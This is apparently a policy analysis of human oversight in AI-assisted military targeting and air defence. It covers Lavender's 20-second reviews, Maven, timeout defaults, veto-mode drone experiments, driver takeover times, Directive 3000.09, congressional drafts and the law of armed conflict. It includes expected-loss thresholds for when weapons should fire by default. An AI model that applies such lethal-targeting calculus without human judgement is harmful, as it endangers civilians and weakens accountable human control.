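The shortest review time in public reporting, about 20 seconds per target, comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One described spending the 20 seconds mainly on checking that the target was male before approving a strike. The officers also said that a sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time.

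One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking the target's sex would remove women whom the system had marked, but it would not catch a man with no link to an armed group, so even a perfect check could leave most of the errors in place.

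The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. If so, the 20 seconds would be only a final look. But Abraham's sources said nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's output.

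Later discussions have not settled the dispute. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. This reporting supports Abraham's account but relies on journalists' sources. Records of which files reviewers opened, and for how long, would be better evidence, but none are public.

### The case for the software

Supporters of these tools argue that they save time. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that AI can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced a process in which people moved detections between eight or nine separate systems, KTVZ reports. According to Semafor, Maven cuts hours or days of strike planning to minutes.

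The best-known claim about staffing comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 CSET study of Maven. It reports that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match the efficiency of a targeting cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence that the software removes a lot of clerical work, but exercises and output figures don't measure whether the targets were right.

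Whether faster preparation helps or harms review depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose the 20 reviewers in the earlier example also prepare the targets, and each target takes four hours to prepare by hand and an hour to check. They can finish 40 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes and they still check each target for an hour, they can finish about 171. If their commander instead wants 1,000 a day, they have two minutes to check each one. Commanders can also use the saved time to cut staff, but the same hour can't go toward more targets, fewer people and better checks all at once.

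The second argument is that AI can do some of the checking. The reported failures at Minab support this argument because software could catch failures like them. Software could flag a target with no recent evidence, compare new satellite images with old ones, search for a school's website, or find an analyst's note in another database. None of these tasks requires it to judge whether somebody is an enemy. Unlike a tired reviewer, it could also repeat them for every target on the morning of a strike.

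According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan of August 2022 included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk, and the Pentagon hired about 166 people for the wider effort. Lawfare describes the school strike as the kind of mistake this work was meant to prevent. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that, since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

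There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told a UK Parliament committee that improvements in accuracy or reductions in collateral damage had "not yet been demonstrated". He was speaking about military AI and autonomous weapons generally, but Shabibi reached a similar conclusion about Maven in Somalia. A useful test would run the software on old records of targets whose current use investigators already know, and count how many outdated records it catches and how many it wrongly clears. The wrongly cleared records matter more, because a reviewer may stop looking once software has "verified" a target. The checks would also have to use fresh sources, because software that consults the same outdated database that produced the target will confirm the mistake.

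### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the critics did not put their case directly to the people who run these systems.

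The witnesses' concern is reasonable, and it goes beyond the usual debate about whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. When a person has two minutes per target and sees only what the software has selected, the software formally counts as support, but in practice it has largely determined the decision.

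But the public evidence doesn't show how often this happens. To find out whether targeting has outpaced verification, Congress would need to know how many targets reviewers received each day, how many people checked them and how long they spent. It would also need the age of the newest evidence for each target and the share of targets that reviewers rejected. For the Iran campaign, only a rough count of targets on the first day is public.

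The military itself may not always know what part AI played in a strike. Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command about an American strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a civilian in Iraq. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used at any point in the targeting, then said the command could not determine whether it had. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct what the software recommended and what the reviewer checked unless units record both at the time of the strike.

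## What should the system do when no answer arrives in time?

A reviewer who runs out of time on a target list can usually postpone the decision on a building until the next day. In air defence, the system's default action takes effect within seconds or minutes if the operator doesn't answer, and designers have to choose that action without knowing why an operator will fail to answer. The operator may be busy with another track, have missed the case, or have lost the link to the system.

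The system can hold fire, act, pass the case to another operator, gain time with a reversible step such as a warning, or abort an action that has already begun.

### What each default costs

Suppose the classifier estimates a 0.6 probability that an object is hostile. With the invented penalties used earlier (100 for a mistaken engagement and 20 for a missed threat), firing has an expected loss of 40 and holding fire has one of 12. Holding remains the better default until a missed threat costs more than about 67, because 0.6 × 67 is about 40. The general rule is:

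**fire by default only if probability hostile > cost of mistaken engagement / (cost of mistaken engagement + cost of missed threat)**

With penalties of 100 and 20, the threshold is 0.83. The deferral rule in the same example hands off cases up to 0.98, so based on these penalties alone, the system should fire by default on unanswered cases between 0.83 and 0.98. At 0.9, for instance, the expected loss is 10 for firing and 18 for holding. But one in ten shots at that confidence would hit something that was not hostile. Timeouts happen mostly in heavy attacks, when the traffic is changing and the confidence scores are least reliable. A commander who fixes the upper handoff threshold for that reason should also make the system hold fire on every unanswered case.

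Passing the case to a second operator can be better than holding. If the second look adds 2 to the expected loss, like the first, and produces an answer in time half the time, the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 12, or 8, compared with 12 for holding. Passing the case on is worthwhile if the chance of a timely answer is above one in six. In a raid, the second operator also has a queue, and if the extra case raises the loss from the second look to 8, the chance has to be above two in three. The transfer also has to happen early. In the aircraft example, a second operator must receive the case within 80 seconds and start on it at once.

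A warning can produce new evidence without ruling out any later action. Suppose 80% of harmless aircraft turn away after a radio warning and only 10% of hostile ones do. The system could then fire only on those that don't turn away.

| Default at p = 0.6 | Threats missed by default, per 100 cases | Mistaken engagements by default, per 100 cases | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 0 | 12 |
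| Act | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Pass on, with half answered in time | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Warn, then fire on those that do not turn | 6 | 8 | 9.2 |

The result for warnings depends on pilots of harmless aircraft hearing them and responding. If fewer than 73% of harmless aircraft turned away, firing on the rest would be worse than holding fire on all of them. USS Vincennes broadcast warnings to Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, and the airliner did not respond. Treating a missing response as a reason to alert another person is therefore safer than treating it as permission to fire.

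Continued tracking is the easiest way to gain time, since it needs no cooperation from the aircraft. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown judged that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet. Tracking helps only if the system hands the case to the operator again when the evidence changes, because otherwise the operator may never return to it.

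Holding and aborting both prevent an immediate attack, but a hold keeps the weapon ready and the case open, so an operator can still approve the attack. After an abort, the system withdraws the weapon or cancels the task, and an attack needs a new decision. Aborting suits a drone that has lost contact on its way to a vehicle, because the scene may change before the link returns. The US directive on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach to engagements that a system cannot complete as intended.

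An enemy can exploit either default by jamming the operator's link. Jamming could make a battery that fires by default shoot at friendly aircraft nearby, and it disables the defence if the default is to hold. Designers can reduce the problem by having the system check why there is no answer. If the link works but nobody has opened the case, the system can sound an alarm or try another operator. If the link has failed, only someone with a separate link can help. The Iranian unit that shot down flight 752 was supposed to hold fire if it lost its link, but its operator did not follow that rule.

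### Incoming missiles, people and vehicles

The best default depends on how much worse a missed threat is than a delay. A missile heading for a ship may kill dozens of people within a minute. A military vehicle parked behind the front line can often be attacked later, so holding fire loses little. The table keeps the penalty for a mistaken engagement at 100 and varies only the penalty for a missed threat.

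| Situation | Penalty for a missed threat | Loss from firing at p = 0.6 | Loss from holding at p = 0.6 | Fire by default above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 20 | 40 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Missile heading for a ship | 500 | 40 | 300 | 0.17 |
| Vehicle that can be attacked later | 5 | 40 | 3 | 0.95 |

In the missile case, firing by default is better even when the object is probably harmless. The system would need to be more than 95% sure that the vehicle was hostile before firing on it by default, and holding fire would still leave a chance to attack after someone had checked.

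A second reason to treat missiles differently is that they carry no people, so destroying one that would have missed wastes an interceptor but usually kills no one. Automatic firing is therefore much easier to accept in a system that stops rockets and shells than in one that attacks vehicles or people.

Both reasons depend on the object being a missile. In four of the five shootdowns described earlier, the system or the crew mistook a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a false track for an incoming missile. Firing at missiles by default is safest when speed and path rule out an aircraft. It is much riskier for cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which can resemble aircraft on radar. Even a strict speed test would not have stopped the 2003 Patriot launch against a false ballistic missile track, because the track itself was wrong.

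### An experiment with a 30-second veto

The drone experiment behind Cummings and Mitchell's capacity formula also compared the two main defaults. Its 12 participants each supervised four drones in a quiet session and a busy one. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full results.

Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The first showed the schedule as a table, the second as a coloured timeline, and the third as a timeline with suggested delays and warnings of busy periods. These correspond to levels 1, 2 and 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In all three, a drone that reached its target circled until the participant armed and fired its weapon. In the fourth, the veto mode, the software armed and fired the weapon unless the participant cancelled during a countdown of up to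 30 seconds.

The veto mode had the highest performance scores and the least waiting. But in the busy session, it scored significantly better than only one of the other three versions, the one that suggested delays, and in the quiet session all four did about equally well. With every version, most of the waiting happened because people failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

The scoring also made automatic firing look better than it would under the penalties in the invented example. Participants lost 45 points for destroying a target that commanders had cancelled and gained 45 for destroying an average valid one, so a wrong attack counted about as much as a missed target. In the invented example, a wrong attack counts five times as much as a missed target.

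Participants wrongly destroyed one target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. In every case, they had already received a red message, with a sound, saying that the target was off the list. Each person had about two opportunities to make this mistake in the quiet session and about three in the busy one, so people made it roughly 4% of the time in the quiet session and 19% in the busy one. The difference between the sessions was statistically significant.

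The difference between the software versions was not statistically significant. If all four had the same underlying error rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 88% of the time. Yet the study's summary stresses that the veto mode led to more of these errors, and describes the victims as friendly targets. The version with the plain table did worst, even though its users had to fire every weapon themselves. The conclusion mentions this, but the summary does not.

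Mitchell and colleagues think that veto-mode users became complacent, and that users of the table scanned it so automatically that they missed the cancellations. Both explanations are plausible, but eight errors among 12 people are too few to test them. The safer reading is that busy people attacked cancelled targets under either default, whether the system required a button press or gave them a 30-second countdown.

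Participants in the veto mode correctly cancelled an arming or firing action on 13 occasions, but used the cancel box for only five. On the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that people understood the problem and were not just clicking boxes. It also suggests that a system should accept a cancellation by any reasonable route, because people under pressure may not use the one its designers expected.

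The experiment also shows a drawback of holding. In one busy session, a participant lost track of a drone's route and left it circling over a target for more than seven minutes, so the drone missed the three targets left on its list. A drone that waits indefinitely for an instruction is safe for the people below it, but it may be useless for the rest of the mission.

These results come from people with 90 to 120 minutes of training. Mitchell and colleagues expect that experts might perform quite differently, particularly in noticing problems. The simulation also ran about four times faster than a real mission.

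A shorter veto period can raise workload and reduce performance. Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ruff and others that found both effects among people supervising four drones. People also tended to carry out the software's proposal themselves before the countdown ended, which made the veto closer to approval. A designer would therefore learn little from counting vetoes in such a system.

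### How long do people need to catch up?

A veto period or a timeout must give the operator time to understand the case and press a button. The most detailed measurements come from research on drivers who take over from an automated car. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was moving compared with their own.

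People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. They needed much longer to judge how the cars were moving than where they were, and movement is often what matters in air defence. The crew of USS Stark knew where the Iraqi jet was but missed its turn, and the crew of USS Vincennes believed that a climbing airliner was descending.

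How long people need also depends on the task. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* tested warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian as well as they did when driving manually. They also cite simulator research in which drivers took 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control.

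Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Average takeover times ranged from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had practised a takeover before. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Times varied more between individuals in conditions where the average was longer.

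An average is therefore a poor basis for a timeout. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, reported in Claims Journal (2017), drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent, and the researchers advised designers to allow for the whole range. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about the 129 studies, noting that collisions happen to unusually slow drivers and that an average hides them. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds may not know what is in the next lane, and an operator who answers that quickly may have read only the label.

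The exact numbers don't transfer to target identification. Drivers look at a familiar kind of scene, nobody is trying to deceive them, and braking is often a reasonable first response. An operator has to work out what a symbol represents, possibly by opening several displays, and neither firing nor holding fire is always safe. The participants in the clip experiment also began each trial with no other task under way, while an operator has to leave another case first. These differences suggest that operators would need longer.

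However, a trained crew may read its own displays faster than a young driver can memorise a road. Participants in the clip experiment had to reproduce the scene after it had disappeared, whereas a radar track stays on the screen. The measured times are less likely to apply to crews than the general pattern, in which people grasp positions before movements and some take many times longer than others. A force could interrupt its own crews during exercises and measure how long they need before they can correctly answer questions about a new track.

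### A legal minimum of five seconds

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws on some of this research in recommending that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

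In a shorter essay, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the group's policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik would apply the minimum to lethal decisions about people and platforms, such as vehicles or boats, when time is not critical. It would not apply to defences against incoming weapons, such as systems that protect armoured vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, or systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Viteznik argues that physics sets the available time in these cases, and that the target is a projectile already in flight.

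The group derives the number from three sources. It says, citing the clip experiment, that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. Viteznik takes an upper limit of ten seconds from research on combat identification, in which position updates delayed by about that long made identification worse. The group also cites the Tornado shootdown, in which it says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds.

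None of the three sources supports a five-second minimum very well. The clip experiment did not test five seconds. Its participants kept improving at placing cars until somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, and at judging speeds until at least 20, so the claim of "little after seven" puts the cutoff too early. The ten-second limit concerns the age of the data. People do worse with positions that are ten seconds old, but that doesn't show that they do worse after studying current positions for more than ten seconds. The British inquiry estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, 12 times the proposed minimum, so it would have complied with the rule and still fired.

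The exemptions are a larger problem because they may depend on the label that the human is supposed to check. If the system mislabels an aircraft as a missile, the engagement looks like a defence against an incoming weapon. All four shootdowns that involved this mistake could have fallen under such an exemption. Congress could narrow the exemption to systems that cannot engage aircraft, or to tracks with a speed and path that no aircraft could match. The first option would not exempt Patriot and Aegis, which defend against both aircraft and missiles.

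A minimum delay also doesn't guarantee that anyone is looking at the case. Viteznik describes a gap between the machine's recommendation and the engagement, but the case may spend that gap waiting in a queue. In the earlier queueing example, where each case takes 30 seconds on average, an operator who receives one case a minute would open a new case before a five-second delay ended only 54% of the time. The figure falls to 28% at 1.5 cases a minute and 11% at 1.8.

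Even an operator who is looking may not use the time. Mitchell's participants had a visible countdown of up to 30 seconds, compared with the proposed minimum of five, and some of them still let the software destroy cancelled targets. The rule also would not affect bulk targeting, because the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine already exceed the minimum.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes much of this. It says the delay is necessary for meaningful oversight but does not guarantee it, and that operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Its better argument is that a legal minimum would make a service justify removing the human pause. The service would have to apply an exemption or sign a waiver, and Congress could count the waivers. At present, a software setting that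 nobody outside the unit ever sees can remove the pause.

A short delay could also prevent some accidents that have little to do with judgement. When the tactical director ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003, the first available launcher fired at once. With a compulsory countdown and an alarm, the crew might have realised that their order was about to launch a missile. But the target was a supposed ballistic missile, so the proposed exemptions would probably have removed the countdown.

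A five-second pause would be a greater disadvantage against fast targets than slow ones. In that time, an aircraft at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 kilometres, and a missile at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres. Viteznik acknowledges that the pause would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that fire at machine speed. It would be almost no disadvantage against a parked vehicle, but a useful minimum pause in that case would be far longer than five seconds.

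The group also wants the time rule to make human approval the normal case. A delay alone doesn't do that, because a system that waits five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects is still in veto mode. To require approval, the law would have to say that the system must hold fire if nobody answers. The House draft of the 2026 defence bill contained no stronger requirements for human control, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

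### Minimum review time and maximum waiting time

A single time limit can't prevent both hurried approvals and late answers. A minimum review time, which should start when the operator opens the case, must pass before an approval counts. This guards against approvals at a glance. The timeout, or maximum waiting time, should start at the handoff, because it guards against cases sitting in the queue until an answer is useless.

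The two limits have to fit into the same time budget. In the aircraft example, which leaves 140 seconds for human review, a 60-second minimum means that nobody can validly approve a case that is still unopened after 80 seconds. The system should move such a case to another operator before then, or start the default action and stop offering approval as an option. The missile in the same example leaves only five seconds for human review. With any minimum above that, the force must choose between automatic fire and no defence, and it is better to make that choice in planning than to give an operator an approval button without enough time to use it.

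A longer minimum also lengthens the queue. Suppose handling times vary as in the simple queueing model, with an average of 30 seconds, and the operator must keep each case open until the minimum has passed.

| Minimum review time | Average time per case | Most cases an operator can handle per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 5 seconds | 30.4 seconds | 1.97 |
| 30 seconds | 41 seconds | 1.46 |

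A five-second minimum hardly slows operators or changes how carefully they review, because only 15% of cases would have taken less than five seconds anyway. A 30-second minimum would affect most cases, but an operator who receives 1.5 cases a minute could no longer keep up, and the backlog would grow as long as cases kept coming. More cases would then reach the timeout and the default action would decide them, so a rule meant to make human judgement more careful can reduce the number of cases that get any. A force that introduces a long minimum therefore has to add operators or hand off fewer cases.

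The minimum wait should apply only to approving an attack. An operator who sees at once that a track is an airliner should be able to reject it immediately. Forcing a delay would add danger in a veto mode and waste time in any other. Exempting rejections also reduces the effect on the queue, since the operator is free as soon as they reject a track.

Target lists need the same two time limits, but much longer ones. The minimum might be half an hour, enough time to find a recent image and compare it with older ones. A nomination that exceeds its maximum waiting time should leave the list and return only with new evidence, because the building or its use may have changed in the meantime.

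### Stopping after approval

An approval can become wrong after an operator gives it. All eight errors in the drone experiment happened this way. The targets were valid when the mission began, but a message later cancelled them. A system that ends the human's role at approval cannot use information that arrives later. On the cruiser Gettysburg, the order to cease fire came minutes after colleagues had recognised the mistake. The Iranian unit fired a second missile at flight 752 half a minute after the first.

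A stop command helps only if it still works by the time someone sends it. In the aircraft example, execution takes 30 seconds. Suppose the interceptor launches after five seconds and flies for the other 25. If somebody needs 15 seconds to notice new evidence, decide and send the command, a control that can only cancel the launch will be too late. A control that can also destroy or divert the interceptor in flight leaves up to 15 seconds to spare. Some weapons can't be destroyed or diverted after launch, and the case for a longer review before launch is stronger for them.

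Somebody also needs the authority to use the control. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that a House bill introduced in July 2026 would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Naming a person to terminate an attack helps only if that person can see the engagement and has a link to the weapon. Letting several people stop the attack would be better still, because the first to notice a mistake may not be at the console, as happened on Gettysburg.

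If more people are allowed to stop a weapon, some will stop it by mistake, which can let a real attacker through. That risk is acceptable when the target is a vehicle, because the force can usually attack it later. There may be no second chance against a missile seconds from impact, so a commander might allow only people who can see the missile's track to stop the weapon. In both cases the system should confirm that the stop has worked, since a crew that wrongly believes it has stopped a weapon will not try anything else.

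For slower attacks, approvals should also expire. If an operator approves a strike on a parked launcher at noon, civilians may be standing next to it by one o'clock. If the approval lapses after a few minutes, the system has to hold fire until somebody looks again. Without an expiry time, somebody has to notice the change, remember the approval and reach the control in time to stop the attack.

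## What do the rules require, and can compliance be tested?

Existing rules leave timeouts and default actions mostly to designers and commanders. They require human judgement, a way to stop the system and realistic testing, but none of the main texts in force sets a minimum review time or limits how many cases one operator may receive. The most detailed of these texts is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

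### Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by how they select targets. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected, as in approval mode. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. A system in veto mode therefore counts as autonomous, even though an operator can stop it.

Designers of both kinds must make sure that the people who command and operate the weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The first version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used the same words. The phrase has been central to the American position in UN talks, according to an annotated edition by the think tank CNAS (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous, and the Arms Control Association noted that the revision did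 not clarify it.

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the phrase requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A person might study an area and decide to send a weapon there, and the weapon could then operate by itself. On that reading, a Patriot battery in automatic mode can comply even if nobody looks at a particular track, because a commander used judgement when choosing the mode.

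This flexibility lets one policy cover both a missile seconds from impact and a parked vehicle. But testers can't fail a system for allowing too little human judgement unless somebody has decided how much is appropriate for the mission.

A weapon system must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If it is still searching when the time runs out, it must stop or ask the operator whether to continue. If jamming has cut its link, it can't ask, so it must stop. In effect, holding fire is the default only outside the set limits, and an autonomous weapon within them may still fire without an operator's answer.

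The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the communications link failed or degraded, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it does not specify how the weapon must respond.

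Removing the rule may matter less than it seems. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link counts as autonomous, so it usually needs approval from senior officials. The old rule also allowed a drone to attack a target that an operator had selected before the link failed, even though civilians might have arrived since.

The directive also accepts a tradeoff between mistaken engagements and missed threats. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and it explicitly rejects removing the risk by never engaging. It gives no number for an acceptable level.

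### Exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from these approvals. It also exempts some systems that an operator supervises, including those that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target equipment, not people.

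The exemption makes sense for fast attacks, which leave little time for approval and in which the target is usually a missile. But saturation attacks are also when operators are most likely to fall behind. Before other autonomous weapons are fielded, reviewing officials must verify that the displays, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. An exempt air-defence system doesn't have to pass that check, though it must still undergo the realistic testing that the directive requires of every weapon it covers.

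The policy is less clear about software that produces target lists. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use software to identify targets and bring them to an operator's attention. A targeting program such as Maven could therefore count as part of a weapon or as a separate planning tool. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more limited update. A wider definition would bring more software under the testing rules, but it would not add a minimum review time to them.

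In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The U.S. Congress passed *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* as part of the 2026 defence bill, and it requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must arrive within 30 days and give the reason, the system and the expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues recommend another notice whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, because a temporary exception could otherwise last for years unnoticed.

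Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the policy to specific weapons.

### The June 2026 order and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The order does not mention review times, workloads or what a system should do when an operator fails to answer.

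The deadline for the update was 3 September. The 2023 version was still in force in July, but a later version may have replaced it since. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the briefing doesn't have to be public.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He was right to ask about testing in particular, because shorter tests could remove one of the few ways to find out whether crews can use a system safely. Looser wording on human judgement might change little, since the current wording is already loose.

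The order also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The methods would be published only "where appropriate". If they stay secret, outsiders will not be able to tell whether they cover overloaded crews.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed requirements on 10 June in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, as well as a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

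The repository could supply some of the cases that accident reports leave out. If a crew nearly fired on a friendly jet but stopped in time, investigators could learn how the crew caught the mistake. But if a case timed out and the system correctly held fire, the case might not count as a near miss, even though nobody had judged it.

The House committee's less detailed version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force. The Senate draft does not directly address the waiver in Directive 3000.09, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

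Neither committee's draft is law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026. The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes, and the president signs, a version that includes them.

### Verifying targets under the law of armed conflict

Commanders also have legal duties whatever technology they use. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In case of doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such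 as a school, is not a military objective.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with five seconds before a missile hits can do little checking, so the law requires little checking of them. A planner reviewing a building on a target list can usually get a recent image of it. A commander might still argue that the pace of a campaign left no time to check, which may have been the case before the Minab school strike. The argument is stronger if the enemy set the pace. If the commander chose to attack 1,000 targets in a day with too few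 reviewers, attacking fewer would have made verification feasible. But the commander's lawyer could reply that surprise has military value and that a slower first day would have cost lives.

The law doesn't settle that disagreement with a number or state how much doubt is too much, so it can't supply a threshold for a confidence score. It does impose a duty that people can't pass to a machine. An operator who approves a label without evidence hasn't verified it, though someone earlier in the process may have.

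### The talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty with new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed human supervision with time to intervene, and limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. The limits on time and area resemble the American duty to stop or ask, but they would bind every state that joined the treaty, and a defence secretary couldn't rewrite them.

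These proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They would not directly cover a system in approval mode or a target list whose names people approve in 20 seconds each. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore come into force without changing bulk targeting.

Opponents of binding limits argue that existing law is sufficient and that better targeting technology can reduce civilian harm. They also worry about rivals, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American military leaders have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This worry is most persuasive for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether an interceptor hits. It is a weaker argument against taking time to verify a fixed target such as a building.

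The talks became more contentious in early 2026. In February the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on the use of its products in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged governments to act. The decision shows that the Pentagon doesn't want a supplier to set its limits, but it is weaker evidence about the limits the Pentagon will set for itself, since Directive 3000.09 remained in force.

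In November 2026, governments at the Geneva talks decided to start drafting international rules. The decision places no new duty on anyone operating a weapon until states adopt a text.

### A civilian comparison from the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

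Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Participants in the robot experiment knew that the machine could make mistakes and still followed its random advice more than half the time. A company could give its staff a slide about the bias without making them any better at catching errors.

The Act's rule on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, is easier to check. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum when the requirement would be disproportionate.

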